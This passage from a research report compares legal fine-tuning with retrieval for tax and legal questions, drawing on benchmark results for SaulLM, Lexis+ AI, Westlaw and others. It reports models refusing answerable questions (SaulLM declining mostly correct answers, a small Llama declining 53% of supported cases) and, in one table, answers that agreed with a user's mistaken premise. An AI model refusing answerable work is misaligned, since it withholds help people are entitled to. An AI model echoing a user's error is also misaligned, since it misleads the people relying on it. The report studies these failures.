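| | SaulLM | 62.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| No examples, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 29.5% | 14.9% |
| | SaulLM | 9.9% | 4.5% | 85.6% |

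Without an instruction to decline, SaulLM was right only about 3 percentage points more often than Mistral 7B, so the legal training seems to have added little knowledge of these facts. The models differed more when the prompt allowed "I don't know". With five examples, SaulLM gave a third as many wrong answers as Mistral 7B, but also fewer right ones. Mistral 7B would therefore score higher on plain accuracy, but SaulLM would lead by about 38 to 25 on a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

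SaulLM's refusals were useful only with some prompts. With five examples in the prompt, adding the instruction removed 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 14 right ones. Without examples, it removed 34 wrong answers and 51 right ones, so SaulLM was mostly refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

These results are evidence against the claim that legal training always makes models abstain less. They don't prove that training on legal documents made SaulLM abstain more, because El Hamdani and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of each model, and the difference may come from the instruction data. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, apart from some manual corrections, so they may have accepted a few wrong answers.

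A larger legal model, SaulLM-54B, was much less cautious in another test. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models to name from memory the cases that US courts had cited in real opinions. SaulLM-54B scored about 4 out of 100, and the best model scored less than 7. On this and two related tasks, 97.7% of SaulLM-54B's low-scoring answers still named a specific authority. That figure is not a fabrication rate, because some of those authorities may have been real cases that the court had not cited.

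The prompt probably explains part of the difference from the smaller SaulLM, because Chen and colleagues told the models to list the relevant cases directly. When they told three other models not to guess, one declined on 37% of questions and another on only 2%, but the citations were no more accurate. SaulLM-54B was the best of the 21 models at finding planted errors in citations, scoring 75.6 against 58.7 for the next best. Chen and colleagues did not test the model that SaulLM-54B was built from, so it is unclear whether legal training made it better at this.

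### Outdated rules

Some legal training data soon goes out of date because the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited law that Parliament had since amended or repealed. In their benchmark, 95 of the 113 tax cases cited such law, though they had chosen cases partly to include changes in the law. A model trained on such decisions would learn many rules that no longer apply.

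Question-and-answer sets also go out of date. The same group had built one on Thailand's civil and commercial code as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations referred to outdated text. That share is small, but the affected answers would be wrong and worded as confidently as the rest.

It is still unknown whether legal training makes an old rule harder to replace than ordinary pretraining does. SteuerEx cannot settle this because it uses exams from 2016 to 2024 and does not test later changes in the law separately. Researchers could test it by training a model on the law as it stood at one date, then asking both the trained model and the original about provisions that changed soon afterwards. They would count how often each model gave the old rule and how often each declined to answer. For example, they could train a model on the $19,000 gift tax exclusion for 2026 and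 ask both models for the 2027 amount. If the trained model answered "$19,000" more often and declined less often, the training would have made the old rule harder to replace.

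## Whether giving the model the legal text works better

A model does not need the 2027 gift tax exclusion in its training data if a search program can find the figure and put it in the prompt. Retrieval therefore avoids the biggest weakness of training, which is that the law keeps changing after training ends. But it also adds errors when the program finds the wrong text or the model misreads what it is given.

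### From question to passage

Suppose someone preparing a late return in 2027 asks, "What was the gift tax exclusion for gifts made in 2026?" A typical system works in five steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the statutes, regulations and guidance into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the question and searches for the closest passages.
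3. It ranks the candidates and keeps the best few.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, along with the question.
5. The language model generates an answer from the whole prompt.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Many systems combine it with a keyword score, which rewards passages that contain the question's rarer words. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, give the embedding score a weight of 80% and the keyword score 20%. With made-up scores for the gift tax question, the ranking might look like this:

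| Passage | Embedding score | Keyword score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS announcement for 2026 ($19,000) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.888 |
| IRS announcement for 2027 ($20,000) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.876 |
| Section 2503(b) ($10,000 before adjustment) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.800 |

The embeddings alone would have put the wrong year first. The keyword "2026" corrects the order, but only by a small margin.

Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on finding the right passage of law. They used code to generate multiple-choice questions on US tax with new names and amounts, so no model could have memorised the answers. In one question, Zahra dies owning property worth $41,000, and Dylan inherits it and later sells it for $37,000. Dylan has a loss of $4,000, because the law measures an heir's gain or loss from the value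 at death.

Four OpenAI models answered such questions with no legal text, with four passages from an embedding search, and with the exact provision that settled each question. Across all the models, making the text more relevant helped only slightly. GPT-4, the strongest, did clearly better with the correct provision than with the search results, so the search often failed to find it. These models are now very old, but supplying the correct text is still the simplest way to separate search errors from reading errors.

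### How the search goes wrong in law

Successive versions of a tax provision often differ by a single number, so their embeddings are almost identical. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) studied the effect on French tax questions. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018, and four cuts brought it to 25% from 2022. If a system stores only the current code, it will answer a question about the 2018 rate with 25% and cite the real article 219.

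They tested eleven models on 209 questions whose answers depend on the date:

| What the models received | Right article and right value |
|---|---|
| No legal text | 3.0% |
| Passages from the current code | 2.7% |
| Passages from all versions, found by a search that uses the date | 98.3% |
| The right article for the date, supplied directly | 99.1% |

The first two figures are low because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and in all but one case the current text did not contain the answer. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that searching by date can nearly eliminate this kind of error. But 84% of the questions named the article, which most taxpayers would not do, and users often leave out the date. A similar filter that Prior and colleagues use for German statutes relies on software finding an "as of" date in the question.

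Passages from the wrong jurisdiction cause similar problems, because states copy each other's wording. One remedy is to label each passage with its source. Maniyar and colleagues added the document's name, its jurisdiction and a summary of the surrounding text to each passage. Among the top four results, the share from the wrong document fell from 39% to 25% for Australian court decisions and from 49% to 10% for merger agreements. A 25% share is still high if each wrong document could contain another state's threshold.

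Splitting a statute into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Nay and colleagues made each subsection a separate passage, averaging about 250 tokens for the US Code. If a grandmother asks whether $30,000 paid to her grandson's university exceeds the gift tax exclusion, the search may return the subsection on the exclusion and miss the one that exempts tuition. A definition that applies "for purposes of this chapter" may also end up in a passage that does not identify the chapter, which leaves its scope unclear. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) lists scope, dates of validity and amendments among the things that similarity search does not capture.

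Other retrieved passages resemble the question but concern different law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Their question to Ask Practical Law AI was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law, which a lawyer would have identified as the issue before searching.

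These failures are easy to miss in testing. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that common measures check whether an answer matches the retrieved text, but not whether that text is the governing law.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues' Stanford study is the best-known test of commercial tools that use retrieval. It compared Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 without search.

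The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. A separate grader who saw only the written criteria agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

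| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than one in six |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). "Hallucinated" includes misgrounded answers, and "incomplete" covers refusals and answers without citations.

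Retrieval is probably part of the reason for the lower hallucination rates. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the 10-point gap between the two is the closest thing here to a comparison of the same model with and without retrieval. The comparison is rough because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages it from declining to answer. A tool can also have a lower rate because it answers fewer questions fully. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination.

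The tools displayed the documents they had found, so the researchers could compare them with the answers and look for likely causes. One hallucination could have several:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not govern the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
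| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better searching would have helped Lexis+ AI most, whereas Westlaw often found relevant documents but described them incorrectly. One Westlaw answer stated that a court had recognised players' ownership of digital property in the game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but kept the sentences that relied on them. If so, a feature meant to protect users made these unreliable claims harder to check.

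In February 2024, before the test, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval in Westlaw's tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The results contradict that claim for these questions. The questions were deliberately difficult, however. Magesh and colleagues say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, and only the companies know what their customers usually ask.

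The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024. The products have changed since, so LLRX advised readers in April 2026 to treat the findings with caution. It also described *U.S. v. Farris*, in which an appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Errors still reach courts through newer tools, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

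### Newer tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three newer legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The scores include partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers were false.

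The legal products scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so the test compares specialist databases with the open web and does not show what a model can do from memory. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of error. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. One of these questions was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial help. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado, which had just repealed its law.

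Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Companies could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore be better than a full set would have been.

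Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems from two search methods and four models, which makes it possible to see what each part contributes. They asked 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%:

| Model | Data protection: keywords | Data protection: embeddings | Civil code: keywords | Civil code: embeddings |
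|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 46% | 32% |

No search method was best for every model, so a firm has to test the combination of model and search method it plans to use. GPT-5 did best with keyword search, while GPT-4 did better with embeddings. The seriousness of the errors is less clear, because a stricter measure, meant to count only contradicted claims, gives higher rates than the broad one for half the systems on the civil code. The two measures therefore can't be based on the same judgements.

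Lawyers normally read and edit a tool's output, so a randomised trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) is relevant because it tested people and tools together. Law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and each completed six tasks. Their work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI.

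These counts are small, and the two products differ in more than retrieval. If the students divided the tasks evenly, they used each tool on about 254 pieces of work, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations average fewer than one per 20 pieces. The students may also have corrected some errors themselves. Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six tasks, by 8–15% with Vincent AI and 10–28% with o1-preview, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Vincent AI had fewer hallucinations but did not produce the best legal analysis. The vendors provided free access but, according to Schwarcz and colleagues, no funding.

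### Training a model to answer or decline

The model should abstain when a search returns nothing useful. Maniyar and colleagues found that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, could not do this reliably from instructions alone. When they told it to decline if the passage was insufficient, it also declined in 53% of the cases where the passage contained the answer.

They then used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one:

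L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])

a is the preferred reply and b is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability from the original model, and β sets the strength of the effect. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is about 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

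The researchers used 1,918 questions about Australian law, each in two versions. With the correct passage in the prompt, the preferred reply was the answer. With a passage from an unrelated document, it was a refusal. They tested the model on 150 other questions:

| Passage in the prompt | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| From an unrelated document | 87.3% | 99.3% |

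The model learned to tell the two situations apart, but the test was easy because a random passage has little to do with the question. A failed tax search is more likely to return last year's threshold or another state's, so a model could pass this test and still accept $18,000 as the exclusion for 2026.

Maniyar and colleagues also did not measure hallucination, which they leave to future work. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, and a wrong dollar amount may barely lower that score. With real search results in the prompt, better retrieval and preference training together raised the score only from 0.848 to 0.866.

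### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Few studies compare training a model with giving it the relevant text on the same questions. The clearest comparison is Lin and colleagues' work on varied study material. Training did as well as supplying the right documents for obscure Wikipedia facts, but much worse for companies' financial filings, which are closer to tax. Both results assume that the search always finds the right documents, so a real retrieval system would have a smaller advantage.

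The closest evidence for law is *Legal-R1* (2026), which adds retrieval to a model that already has legal training. On 500 questions that asked for the wording of Chinese provisions, retrieval improved the score on 364. Without retrieval, the trained model gave an outdated version of a consumer protection article that left out a clause on personal information, and it gave article 32 of another law when asked for article 36. Having the text helps most when the task is to recite it, so retrieval could help much less on questions that require legal analysis.

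Combining legal training with retrieval may work better than retrieval alone. Legal-R1 averaged 60.3 across its tests, compared with 55.9 for Qwen3-8B, a general model with a search tool. On one set of tests, Legal-R1 took 2.33 turns per question against 0.35 for Qwen3-8B, so part of its advantage may come from searching more often. These results don't show how much the legal training contributed.

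Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use passages instead of memorising facts. In a method called RAFT, most training examples mix the right passage with irrelevant ones, while some include only irrelevant ones. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies RAFT to a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. A tax version could include last year's threshold among the irrelevant passages. Maniyar and colleagues did not test this, because they chose their irrelevant passages at random.

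For a tax firm, the two methods differ in these ways:

| | Retrieval | Domain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Add the new text and label it with its dates | Train again, then retest older facts |
| Checking an answer | Open the passage | Find a source separately |
| Main cost | Searching and longer prompts for every question | Preparing data and training, repeated when the law changes |
| Likely remaining errors | A real source for the wrong year, place or point, or a misread passage | A figure or citation wrongly recalled from memory |

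Retrieval could cost more than occasional training for a firm that answers many routine questions. Legal-R1 used about 10,900 tokens per question on one set of tests, 27 times as many as GPT-5.4-Mini, which averaged only 3.4 points lower overall. Models also still make many errors when given documents, as TaxLab's test with IRS guidance showed.

For amounts that change every year, being able to update the source text and check answers against it matters more than the cost of each question. When the IRS announced the $20,000 exclusion for 2027, a firm with a retrieval system could add the announcement the same day and keep the 2026 announcement for late returns. If the system then gives $20,000 for a 2026 gift, an accountant can open the cited passage and see that it is for the wrong year. The accountant can't check a fine-tuned model's answer this way if the model answers from memory, without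 a source passage.
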